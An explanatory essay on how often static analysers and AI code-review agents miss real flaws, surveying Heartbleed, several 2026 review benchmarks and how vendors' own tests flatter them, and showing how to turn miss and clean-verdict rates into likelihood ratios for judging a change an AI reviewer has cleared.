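In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. OpenSSL had a feature called a heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and the other sends it back to show that the connection still works. The message states its own length. OpenSSL trusted that number, so an attacker could send a single byte, state a length of about 64,000, and receive the byte followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That could include passwords and encryption keys. Three lines of the code carry the flaw:

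```c
unsigned char *p = &s->s3->rrec.data[0];  /* the message received */
n2s(p, payload);                          /* read its stated length */
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);                  /* copy that many bytes */
```

Leading commercial analysers had not reported Heartbleed, although they had checks for this sort of mistake. These checks usually rely on taint analysis, in which the analyser marks data that an outsider controls as tainted, follows it through the program, and warns if a tainted number decides how much memory to copy without any check on its size. According to Synopsys' *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*, Coverity's engineers ran their current analyser on the vulnerable version of OpenSSL and could not produce the warning with any settings. The copying step was easy to identify, since `memcpy` is the standard C function for it, but the analyser did not recognise that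 the field `data` in the first line held bytes from the network, so it did not treat `payload` as tainted.

The bytes reached that field by a route so convoluted that the engineers had trouble following it even by hand. GrammaTech's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar* describes the same difficulty with a rival analyser and attributes it partly to function pointers, variables that determine which function the program calls next. If an analyser can't determine which function will run, it can't determine what that function does to the data. Regehr, in *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*, argues that this sort of indirection defeats analysers in practice much more than the halting problem does.

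Coverity's engineers solved this without tracing the route. The second line uses `n2s`, which swaps the order of two bytes. Networks send the larger part of a number first, while most processors store the smaller part first, so programs often swap bytes when they receive a number. Byte swaps are rare elsewhere, apart from some cryptographic and image-processing code, according to Black Duck's copy of the Coverity article. So the engineers made the analyser treat any swapped value as tainted, and the warning appeared. In *Heartbleed and static analysis*, Lippert first wrote that Coverity's analyser did not yet detect such defects, then added that the company had released an update that did.

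Coverity's new check was clever and quickly added, but it came after the flaw's location was public. In a message archived by Openwall (2015), the sender asked whether the toolmakers' improvements would catch a large range of related problems or mainly find Heartbleed again, and judged that for static analysers the answer was in many cases mixed. The new check looks for byte swaps, so it would still miss a flaw of the same kind if the program read its length from a single byte, which needs no swapping. A test set containing Heartbleed now also gives Coverity credit for a flaw it missed before the flaw was public.

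### Functions the analyser doesn't know

Static analysers have missed many known flaws besides Heartbleed. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared four traditional analysers with AI-based detectors on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. CodeQL, the only traditional tool they applied to all 265, missed 86%. SpotBugs missed 85% of the 155 in Java. Neither Semgrep, which looks for patterns in the text of the code, nor the Clang Static Analyzer found any of the 110 in C and C++.

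Two general-purpose coding agents did much better. OpenAI's Codex missed 38% of the 265 vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's Claude Code missed 28%. The researchers switched off internet search, but all the vulnerabilities were already public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Using AI did not guarantee a good result. KNighter, one of the specialised detectors, uses a language model to write new checks for the Clang analyser, and it found none of the C and C++ vulnerabilities.

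Li and colleagues traced many of the misses to functions that a tool did not recognise. Fifty of the C and C++ vulnerabilities were memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. Standard C programs reserve memory with `malloc` and release it with `free`, but large projects often have their own functions for both. An analyser that doesn't recognise those functions can't detect that the memory was reserved, so it doesn't check whether the memory is released. When the researchers gave CodeQL a list of the right functions for each project, the number of leaks it found rose from three to 28. The agents gained less because they had already identified many of the functions. Codex went from 34 to 45, and Claude Code from 40 to 48.

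With the list, CodeQL still missed 22 flaws. When a program stores newly reserved memory inside a larger object, CodeQL's built-in checks treat another part of the program as responsible for releasing it. This prevents many false alarms, but it also hides the leak when no other part releases the memory.

The researchers also ran the tools on recent versions of 24 open-source projects and modules, for which nobody had a list of flaws in advance. On one of them, the multimedia program GPAC, CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about a single class of error, and about three quarters of a sample were false. On the Linux kernel's memory-management and sound code, which together have nearly 1.4 million lines, CodeQL, Semgrep and the Clang analyser reported no memory leaks. Codex reported eight in the same code and graded six of them as real. It graded every tool's warnings in this part of the study, including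 its own, and the researchers checked 621 of its grades by hand and agreed with 94% of them. If even one of the six leaks is real, the other three tools gave a clean verdict on code containing a flaw they were checking for.

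## How often AI reviewers miss real flaws

The coding agents in Li and colleagues' comparison could search whole projects, but an AI reviewer on a pull request gets one change, a limited budget and, usually, an instruction to report only what matters. In studies published in 2026, such reviewers missed between about a fifth and more than nine tenths of flaws. The rates vary partly because of differences in the models and the kinds of flaw, and partly because of disagreement over what should count as a flaw.

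### Where a flaw gets lost

An agentic reviewer is a language model working in a loop. At each turn it takes one action, such as opening a file or searching for a name, and uses the result to choose the next. A review usually starts with the diff. The model then opens the changed files, searches the repository for related code, lists possible flaws and checks them, mostly by reading more code. At the end it drops those that look wrong or trivial and reports the rest.

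OpenAI's CriticGPT, from June 2024, handled simpler tasks than later reviewers and wasn't suitable for everyday use. Most other early attempts gave the model only the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), OpenAI's account of its Codex reviewer, reports that a GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the whole repository and run code.

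Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, found the pull request that introduced each one, and had agents review it without telling them that it contained a bug. They named the resulting benchmark CRBugBench. Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews, reported something about that file in 80.2%, and named the bug in 56.2%. So in every 100 reviews, agents missed the bug about 44 times: in about 4 they never opened the file, in 15 they opened it but reported nothing about it, and in 24 they reported some other problem there.

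The missing ownership check in the invoice route could go unreported because of a failure at any of these points. The agent will almost certainly open the file, since the diff names it, but it may never look at how other routes decide who can see an invoice. It may notice that this route has no check and assume that shared code does the checking. Or it may suspect a problem, fail to confirm it, and leave it out of the review.

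Agents also miss flaws because they trust the code and the text describing it. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

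Running the code would expose some of these mistakes. When Opus 5 reviewed a change to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code, and found that it worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tried. But the agents ran code in only 8% of their turns, compared with 75% for reading and searching. Reviews also varied in length. Half of Opus 5's were still going at turn 35, while half of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol had finished by turn 17. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 luna, found about 36% of the bugs at its lowest effort setting and 57% at its highest, for 23 times the cost. If Copilot's Lite and Max settings differ nearly that much, a clean verdict from Lite is weaker evidence than one from Max.

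### What the filter holds back

The last step, dropping findings, is partly a business decision, since developers bypass a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues express OpenAI's preference for precision as a formula. The value of showing a finding is:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that catching an ordinary bug before the merge saves 60 minutes of work, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the reviewer assigns a probability p that a finding is real, reporting it saves an expected 60p − 5 − 20(1 − p) minutes, or 80p − 25, which is positive only when p is above about 31%. The reviewer should therefore not report a bug to which it assigns a 30% probability, even though three in ten such findings would be real.

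The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If leaked invoices would create 100 hours of work for the company, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 0.4%, so almost any suspicion would be worth a comment. But the reviewer has to guess the stakes from the code, and a filter that requires the same confidence for every finding would drop the invoice flaw along with the trivial ones. A clean verdict from such a reviewer means only that no candidate problem passed the filter.

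OpenAI makes the opposite trade-off when it trains models to write code. The automated checks in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms are acceptable because no developer has to read them. Teams that use the Codex reviewer can also adjust the trade-off with their own instructions. A model's recall in a laboratory test may therefore have been measured at a setting that tolerates many more false alarms than the one used on a team's pull requests.

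CRBugBench gives some idea of how many bugs go unreported when a reviewer is instructed to report only important findings. Its agents normally worked under that instruction, which is part of the review prompt from GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. When the researchers requested comprehensive findings instead, the share of bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 named in its first ten findings rose by about seven percentage points, at little extra cost. Some of that gain may come from a more thorough search rather than looser filtering. Opus 5 gained less than two points, probably because it already wrote about six findings per review with the standard prompt.

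### Vulnerabilities in the changes that introduced them

Many tests of security review recreate a flaw by reversing its later fix, which produces a small diff centred on the relevant lines. Real flaws usually enter code through changes made for another purpose. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used those original changes instead. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 of them from nine widely used C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome.

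An AI agent used each flaw's public security record and fix to trace the flaw to the change that introduced it. Such tracing is unreliable, so the researchers checked the results. In most cases, they ran an input that triggers the flaw on three versions of the program. The flaw had to be absent before the change, present after it, and absent again once they added the later fix. Mechanical checks, mostly of this kind, confirmed 217 cases. People judged the other 48, which included timing errors that a test run may not expose. In seven of the cases, the change was a failed fix that left the flaw in place.

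The reviewing agent received the diff, the commit message and the repository, but no project history or web access. For each case, it also separately reviewed the same change with the later fix added.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, judged the reports. Before assessing a report, it wrote down three to six conditions that distinguish the flaw from similar ones nearby, such as what triggers it and which check is missing. It then looked for a finding in the report that met these conditions and confirmed that the flaw was present in the version under review. A warning about the right line got no credit if it gave the wrong cause. A second judge model agreed on 96.9% of the non-empty reports on flawed changes. The researchers checked 25 of the disagreements by hand and sided with Opus 5.5 in 21.

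Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1% across eight models. The table gives the corresponding miss rates and those for the two largest classes of flaw.

| Model | All 265 flaws missed | Memory-safety flaws missed | Logic errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22% | 16% | 30% |
| GPT-6 sol | 24% | 18% | 33% |
| GLM 5.3 | 25% | 14% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 14% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41% | 31% | 56% |
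| GPT-5.6 sol | 44% | 30% | 57% |
| GPT-6 luna | 45% | 31% | 56% |
| MiniMax M3 | 68% | 60% | 81% |

The differences among the top four models are small enough to be chance, but the gap between them and the models below is too large to be chance. That gap can close quickly. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

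On average, the models found 73.1% of memory-safety flaws, such as using memory after releasing it, and 51.5% of logic errors. One likely reason is that a memory-safety flaw breaks a rule that applies to every C program, while recognising a logic error requires knowing what the particular program is supposed to do. About a third of the logic errors came from V8, the project where the models did worst overall, but in the other projects every model also found a smaller share of logic errors than of memory-safety flaws.

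Recall was 69.6% when one file was enough to explain the flaw and 38.5% when the explanation involved five or more. Diff size doesn't account for this, because the drop also appeared among diffs of similar size.

In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but described a different mechanism. In another 22%, it reported nothing. A nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program would later release. All eight agents reported something about that file. Four said that the program failed to release the memory, and the three GPT agents described a logic bug. A developer who followed either diagnosis could have changed the code without fixing the dangling pointer.

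The repaired changes show why the judge had to require findings to identify the flaw's mechanism. With that requirement, it never credited the agents with finding a flaw that had been removed. If it had accepted any finding in the right file, it would have done so in 75% of the repaired changes, which is higher than the agents' actual average recall of 63% on the flawed ones.

The researchers also tested two harnesses made for security work. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and runs its loop. With GPT-5.6 sol, recall was 8.3 points lower in OpenAI's Codex Security than in the ordinary Codex harness, at about five times the cost. Most of the loss came from reviews that reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the 260 cases it completed, at about ten times the cost. It found six of the flaws that no model had found in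 an ordinary harness. However, it also produced 8.4 findings per review instead of 2.5, and the reports on those six flaws each had at least 14. A team that chose a security product by name could therefore get one that misses more flaws, or one that finds more but adds noise.

These figures have limits, most of which the researchers point out. Every change in the main test contains a flaw, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms. Each agent reviewed each change only once, although results can vary from run to run. The judge model was also one of those tested, but replacing it with the other judge model changed only seven verdicts on its own reports, in both directions. The models may have seen some of these public flaws in training. For five models, the researchers compared flaws fixed before and after the training cutoff and found no clear difference, though the uncertainty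 was large. All nine projects are systems software, so the 51.5% is not an estimate for ownership checks in an invoicing service.

### Blocking the right change for the wrong reason

In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, on 31 vulnerable pull requests. Their benchmark, MalPR-Bench, scores separately whether a reviewer blocks a vulnerable pull request and whether it names the actual vulnerability. They counted a serious security finding as a block. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 pull requests but named the vulnerability in only 16.

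Like the invoice route, 14 of the 31 changes lacked a check they needed. CodeRabbit blocked nine of those 14 and named the missing check in three. In one of the other six, users could resume a saved run of an automated task by sending the run's ID, and the code didn't check that the run belonged to their project. CodeRabbit blocked that change over an unrelated concern about how the web page displayed secrets.

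A wrong diagnosis of this kind can lead to a clean verdict. The author fixes the display of secrets, the reviewer runs again and finds nothing more to report, and the change is clean after revision with the vulnerability still in it. Chen and colleagues scored single reviews, so their results can't show how often this happens. But it did happen in the invoice example, where the comment about missing invoice numbers led to a clean verdict.

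When the flaw is a missing check, there is no faulty line to flag, so the reviewer has to work out that a check belongs there, often by comparing the new code with older code that does a similar job. In seven of the 31 cases, the necessary evidence was in files that the pull request didn't touch, and CodeRabbit identified none of those vulnerabilities. Access to the files isn't enough. The researchers also let a Codex agent search the full repository in three cases where finding the flaw depended on a comparison with similar code that had no direct link to the change. In six runs, two per case, the agent blocked the change four times but never for the right reason.

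These numbers are small, and the researchers had a stake in the result because they had built a competing reviewer, PRGuard. One version of PRGuard blocked 22 of the 31 and named the vulnerability in 22. PRGuard had also originally discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities, though with a different model than in this comparison. One of the 12 is similar to the invoice flaw. An online shop's payment software accepted an order number without checking whose order it was, so a stranger could change another customer's delivery address. The software's developers confirmed the flaw.

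### Bugs that human reviewers had let through

When Linux kernel developers fix a bug, they often include a "Fixes:" line that identifies the earlier change responsible. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, used these lines to test Sashiko, an AI reviewer that he and colleagues at Google had built. The test used 1,000 recent bugs, unfiltered for difficulty, that human reviewers had missed. Sashiko found 53% of them.

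The human score is zero because of how Gushchin chose the bugs. A bug gets a "Fixes:" line only after reviewers have missed it, so the collection leaves out every bug they caught. Kernel reviewers would score zero on this test whether they catch 20% of all bugs or 90%. The comparison therefore shows that Sashiko can find about half of the bugs people miss, but not that it is a better reviewer than they are. For a project that will use both, the share of missed bugs it can find is arguably more useful to know.

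The same selection probably makes Sashiko look worse than it is. CRBugBench includes both bugs that human reviewers caught and bugs they missed. Opus 5 named 79.6% of the caught bugs in its first five findings but only 64.2% of the missed ones, and all ten models in the study showed the same pattern. Bugs that people miss tend to be harder for AI too, so Sashiko would presumably find more than 53% of the bugs in changes that nobody has reviewed yet. Gushchin adds that some of the 1,000 bugs, such as certain performance problems, are nearly impossible to notice by reading code.

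The false-alarm rate that comes with that 53% is less clear. Sashiko's documentation puts it "well within" 20%, based on limited manual checks, and says that most of the false alarms are debatable. It also warns that the tool may find a bug on one run and miss it on the next. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), kernel maintainer Andrew Morton, who wanted to make the tool mandatory for changes to memory management, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, replied that this counted reviews, not comments. A review that found one real bug and made four mistaken comments would count as a hit.

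### Human comments as an answer key

Many benchmarks of general code review compare the AI's comments with people's comments on the same pull request. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models this way on 350 pull requests. The models found between 15% and 31% of the problems that people had raised, but this doesn't show that they missed 69% to 85% of flaws.

Most review comments are questions, suggestions for clearer names or preferences rather than reports of flaws, and code authors sometimes accept them just to be agreeable. CRBugBench sampled 8,639 human comment threads that had already passed several quality filters, and only 865 described a bug that the code author then addressed. A model that ignored the other 90% would score badly on a benchmark that included every thread, even though it might be good at finding bugs.

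Human comments are also incomplete. An AI that reports a real flaw the human reviewers overlooked gets no credit and may lose points for a false alarm. If the AI and the human reviewers overlook the same flaw, the benchmark doesn't count a miss. The second error is worse for interpreting a clean verdict, because it hides the cases in which both approved flawed code.

For *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract the changes reviewers had requested in 1,000 pull requests, and traced later fixes back to look for problems the reviewers had missed. They found AI reviewers were better at spotting functional errors than problems such as outdated documentation. Merging several reviews of the same change improved a combined score for precision and recall by up to 44%. The benefit looks smaller with a newer model. In CRBugBench, merging five reviews by GPT-5.6 sol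 raised recall by about five points, for more than five times the cost.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, which turns human review comments into automatic tests. A coding agent revises the program according to the AI's review, and the review succeeds if the revised program passes. This avoids comparing the AI's wording with the human's, but a review can fail because it suggests a different fix for the same flaw. In one case, a human reviewer objected that a database field was too short and asked for a type with no length limit. Claude Code made the same objection but suggested a higher limit or a note about the limit, so its review failed.

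Other benchmarks use bugs that developers later fixed instead of human comments. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine reviewers on 174 such bugs in Python projects, and the best found about a third.

| Benchmark | What the AI should find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-PRBench | Problems raised in human comments | 15% to 31%, eight models given only the diff |
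| c-CRAB | Problems raised in human comments, turned into tests | About 40%, all the tested tools combined |
| CR-Bench-v2 | Bugs fixed after the merge | About 33%, best of nine reviewers |
| CRBugBench | Bugs caught in review or fixed after the merge | 72%, best of ten models |

The gap between the last two rows is mostly due to which models were tested. GPT-5-mini, an older and cheaper model, found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 at its best, and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that were fixed after the merge. The best score on CRBugBench rose from 48% to 72% between the models of February and July 2026, so a miss rate measured on last year's model is a poor guide to this year's.

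SWE-PRBench also found that all eight models did worse when Kumar added surrounding code and other material to the prompt. This may not contradict OpenAI on the value of context, because Kumar gave each model a fixed text, while OpenAI's reviewer can choose which files to open. A model may well benefit from code it looked up to answer a question and still lose track of the diff when other code is added to its prompt.

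For some kinds of problem, current AI reviewers miss almost everything that people raise. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a repository. Three agents, each with access to the full repository, raised 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised and the researchers had validated. Many of those concerns were about whether an instruction was true, up to date or necessary. Teams often keep their rules for AI reviewers in files like these, so an AI reviewer's approval of a change to its own rules is very weak evidence that the rules are right.

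### Why vendors tend to win their own tests

A company that tests its own reviewer can choose the measure on which it does well. In CR-Bench-v2, for example, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Only the second figure is relevant to a clean verdict. OpenAI reports that authors change their code after 52.7% of its reviewer's comments and that over 80% of reactions are positive. Like GitHub's figures, these cover only cases where the reviewer commented, so they don't measure how many flaws it missed.

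Measured recall also depends on the choice of test cases. The version of PRGuard that had discovered the 12 vulnerabilities identified all 12 when the researchers tested it on them. They warned that this score was biased and left that version out of their main comparison, but a vendor might advertise such a score without the warning. Tuning a tool on the test cases has a similar effect. Sashiko's recall rose from the low 30s to 53% in a couple of months as its developers improved the prompts and moved to better models. Gushchin doesn't say whether they tried out the prompts on the same 1,000 bugs. If they did, the tool's recall on new bugs is probably lower than 53%.

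A developer also knows how to set up its own product. Most of the CRBugBench researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they ran their main tests in GitHub's Copilot harness. Anthropic's models did worse in Anthropic's own Claude Code than in Copilot. People who know a tool well can get more out of it without intending any unfairness, though Copilot may also be the better harness for this job. Finally, a vendor whose product does badly in its own test has little reason to publish the result.

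Independent tests avoid most of these problems, but nearly all of them use public code. The CRBugBench researchers also built 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company, where recall fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public projects, and more of them required knowledge of the project. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The invoicing company's code is also private, though much smaller, and its unwritten rule about who may read an invoice is something no model could have learned in training.

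## From a miss rate to a justified degree of belief

To work out the chance that a cleared change is flawed, the team needs to know the reviewer's miss rate, how often the reviewer clears code without the flaw, and how common the flaw was before any review.

### Multiplying the odds

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the number of flawed changes with the number of sound ones. In the invented counts used earlier, 20 of 200 changes contained a flaw and 180 did not, so the odds of a flaw were 20 to 180, or 0.111. The reviewer cleared 8 of the flawed changes (40%) and 174 of the others (96.7%). Among the cleared changes, the odds are therefore 8 to 174, or 0.046. The flawed side shrank to 40% of its size and the sound side to 96.7%, so the odds changed by a factor of 40/96.7, or 0.41. This factor is the likelihood ratio, and the same reasoning works with any counts:

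odds of a flaw after a clean verdict = odds before × P(clean if flawed) ÷ P(clean if not flawed)

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. Here 0.046/1.046 is 4.4%, which matches the 8 flawed changes among the 182 cleared.

The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem, and doctors use it to interpret negative test results. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that the ratio for a negative result normally lies between 0, which excludes the disease, and 1, which has no diagnostic value. In *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019) classify a ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence that the disease is absent, 0.1 to 0.2 as moderate evidence, and 0.2 to 0.5 as weak evidence.

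The script that posts "no issues" on every pull request has a ratio of 1, because it clears flawed and sound changes equally often. Its recall is zero, so any test would reveal that it misses every flaw. But a reviewer with respectable recall can be nearly as uninformative, because recall doesn't measure how often the reviewer clears sound code.

Baeyens and colleagues describe a medical case of this, the O'Brien test for a tear in the cartilage rim of the shoulder socket. In pooled studies the test detects 66% of tears, so 34% of patients with a tear test negative. Only 36% of patients without a tear test negative, so the ratio is 34/36, or 0.94. In a clinic where 6% of patients have a tear, 94% of those who test negative don't have one, about the same share as among all the clinic's patients.

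### What an empty report is worth

To calculate the likelihood ratio for an AI reviewer, we need to know how often it reports nothing on flawed changes and how often it reports nothing on similar changes without the flaw. The SecPRBench benchmark provides both rates, because each agent reviewed 265 changes containing known vulnerabilities and a repaired version of each. Yang and colleagues don't give likelihood ratios, but we can calculate them from the published rates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported nothing on 6 of the 265 flawed changes (2.3%) and on 14.7% of the repaired ones, a ratio of about 0.15.

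The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 1,000 changes, assuming that 50 of them contain a vulnerability.

| Reviewer | No findings on flawed changes | No findings on repaired changes | Likelihood ratio | Changes cleared out of 1,000 | Flawed changes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3% | 14.7% | 0.15 | 141 | 1 (0.8%) |
| GPT-6 sol | 5.3% | 17.4% | 0.30 | 168 | 3 (1.6%) |
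| GPT-5.6 sol | 15.5% | 40.4% | 0.38 | 392 | 8 (2.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 0.42 | 70 | 2 (2.2%) |
| Codex Security, with GPT-5.6 sol | 27.2% | 45.7% | 0.60 | 448 | 14 (3.0%) |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.0% | 24.2% | 0.83 | 240 | 10 (4.2%) |

A clean verdict from Opus 5.5 lowers the chance of a vulnerability from 5% to 0.8%, but only about one change in seven gets a clean verdict. An empty report is fairly strong evidence when the reviewer almost always finds something to report. Codex Security clears nearly half of the changes, and 3% of those contain a vulnerability. A clean verdict from MiniMax M3 barely lowers the chance from 5%.

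A clean verdict from Sonnet 5 is about as informative as one from GPT-5.6 sol, even though Sonnet 5 reported nothing on only 3.0% of flawed changes, a fifth of GPT-5.6 sol's rate. Sonnet 5 also rarely reported nothing on repaired changes, so the ratio of the two rates is almost the same for both models. Moving GPT-5.6 sol into the Codex Security harness made its clean verdicts more common but less informative, because it produced many more empty reports on flawed changes and only a few more on repaired ones.

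None of these ratios uses the miss rate. Opus 5.5 missed 69 of the 265 vulnerabilities, but in 63 of those cases it reported something else, so those changes did not get a clean verdict. Someone who divided its 26% miss rate by 14.7% would get a ratio of 1.8 and wrongly conclude that a clean verdict from Opus 5.5 makes a vulnerability more likely.

### Clean after revision

Those other 63 misses matter once authors start addressing the comments. Of the 50 flawed changes in the example, Opus 5.5 clears one, diagnoses the vulnerability in 37, and comments only on something else in 12. Suppose the authors fix every diagnosed vulnerability and address all the other comments without happening to fix the other vulnerabilities, until all 1,000 pull requests have a clean verdict. Thirteen vulnerabilities remain, 12 of them in the 859 changes that became clean only after revision. That is 1.4% of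 those changes, compared with 0.8% of the changes that were clean on first pass.

The gap is less than twofold, and with so few empty reports it could be due to chance. But 1.4% is close to a best case, since it assumes that authors properly fix every correctly diagnosed vulnerability. If they fix half of the diagnosed vulnerabilities and dismiss the other half as false alarms, 3.5% of the changes that are clean after revision are flawed. If they dismiss them all, the figure is 5.7%, slightly worse than the original 5% because a change that draws comments is a little more likely to be flawed than one that doesn't. The reviewer's last report is empty in all these cases, so a clean verdict after revision justifies much less confidence than one on the first pass, unless the team knows what happened to the findings.

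The empty report on the final run is some evidence, but the team can't multiply by 0.15 again. That ratio comes from first reviews of all the flawed changes. Opus 5.5 has already misdiagnosed or overlooked the 12 vulnerabilities that remain, so it will probably miss them more often than average on a second run. Some products also hide new findings about unchanged code on later runs, which makes an empty report more likely.

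An automated reviewer often still reports findings after a correct fix. In SecPRBench reviews where the model's only finding named the actual vulnerability, 44% of the reports on the repaired version were empty, averaged over the eight models. Where the only finding was about something else, 16% were empty. A team that requires a clean verdict before merging will therefore have to dismiss findings or make more edits, and each edit can introduce a new flaw.

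A change that draws comments may also have several problems. Zeng and colleagues tested a tool called PR-Review, using the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 500 pull requests that had needed changes. Recall was 38% for pull requests with one problem, 24% for those with two, 16% for those with three, and 9% for those with five or more, so the tool found roughly half a problem per pull request whether there were two problems or five. About two thirds of these problems concerned things like structure and documentation, not faulty behaviour, and newer models find more. But if the pattern holds for them, fixing everything the reviewer reports removes a smaller share of the flaws from a bad pull request than from a nearly good one.

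### How far these ratios can be trusted

Opus 5.5's ratio is based on six empty reports. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.36, so the 0.8% in the table could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.8%. The interval for Codex Security is 0.47 to 0.75, so the difference between the two is fairly certain. The interval for MiniMax M3 is 0.60 to 1.14, which includes 1, so its clean verdicts may be uninformative.

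The repaired changes are an imperfect substitute for sound code. Each lacks one known vulnerability but may have others, and the calculation counts a correct report of one of those as a false alarm. The agents also reviewed the repaired changes in a later version of the project, which could include unrelated edits.

Ordinary changes also tend to draw fewer comments than those in SecPRBench, where half of the flawed changes had at least 173 changed lines. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's reviewer had findings on 84% of the company's pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, but on only 31% of those with fewer than 50. It therefore cleared 16% of the large changes and 69% of the small ones. These figures should be close to its rates for sound changes, since most changes are presumably sound. If it also cleared 10% of flawed changes of either size, a number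 invented for illustration, dividing that 10% by the rates for sound changes would give a ratio of about 0.6 for large changes and 0.14 for small ones. So a clean verdict on a small change may be better evidence than the SecPRBench ratios suggest.

Yang and colleagues told the agents they ran in Claude Code to report each plausible failure and state any uncertainty, while commercial reviewers usually filter out less certain findings. Filtering produces more empty reports on both flawed and sound changes, so it could raise or lower the ratio. The GPT models ran in a different harness with different instructions, so the differences between rows of the table aren't due to the models alone.

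Doctors like likelihood ratios partly because, in principle, the same ratio works whether a disease is rare or common, but only if the cases are similar. Baeyens and colleagues warn of spectrum bias, which makes a test look too accurate when a study leaves out mild or borderline cases. SecPRBench covers only systems software, and only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found and fixed. The invoicing company's missing ownership check is closest to the logic errors, which Opus 5.5 missed much more often than memory-safety flaws, so the company shouldn't assume that 0.15 applies to it.

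### Choosing a base rate

The 5% used so far is an assumption. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for doctors, lists the difficulty of estimating the probability before the test as one of the method's limitations, and the same difficulty arises with software.

Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues traced known vulnerabilities back to the commits that introduced them (*Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, 2025). They found about one such commit for every 17 others in the multimedia program FFmpeg, also one of the nine SecPRBench projects, and about one for every 217 in the Linux kernel. Su, Pradel and Chen counted bugs of every kind in Firefox (*RippleGUItester*, 2026). Of 97,347 pull requests merged between May 2019 and January 2025, 12.2% introduced new bugs, despite automated tests and human review.

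The next table shows the chance that a cleared change is flawed at each of these base rates, and at an assumed 30% for especially risky work. Every row uses the SecPRBench ratios, which apply only to vulnerabilities, so the Firefox row is purely illustrative.

| Base rate | After a clean verdict from Opus 5.5 | From Codex Security | From MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Linux, known vulnerabilities) | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
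| 5.6% (FFmpeg, known vulnerabilities) | 0.9% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 12.2% (Firefox, all bugs) | 2.1% | 7.6% | 10.3% |
| 30% (assumed) | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |

A change to Linux that MiniMax M3 has cleared looks safer than a change to FFmpeg that Opus 5.5 has cleared, but that is because the base rate in Linux is low. MiniMax M3's verdict hardly changes it. A team that reports "99.6% of the changes our reviewer cleared were fine" could be in the same position as the shoulder clinic.

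All of these base rates are probably too low, because they include only flaws that somebody has found. *Code-centric Learning-based Just-In-Time Vulnerability Detection* (2023) notes that a commit not linked to a known vulnerability might still contain an unknown one, and Su and colleagues call their 12.2% conservative for a similar reason.

The definition of a flaw also makes a large difference. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests written by AI coding agents. Within 30 days, 22.9% of them had a later bug fix that touched at least one of the same files. When the researchers checked the fixes and counted only those that repaired a mistake in the original pull request, the figure was 4.5%. A team could reasonably start from either number, depending on whether it had time to check, and the answers would differ about fivefold.

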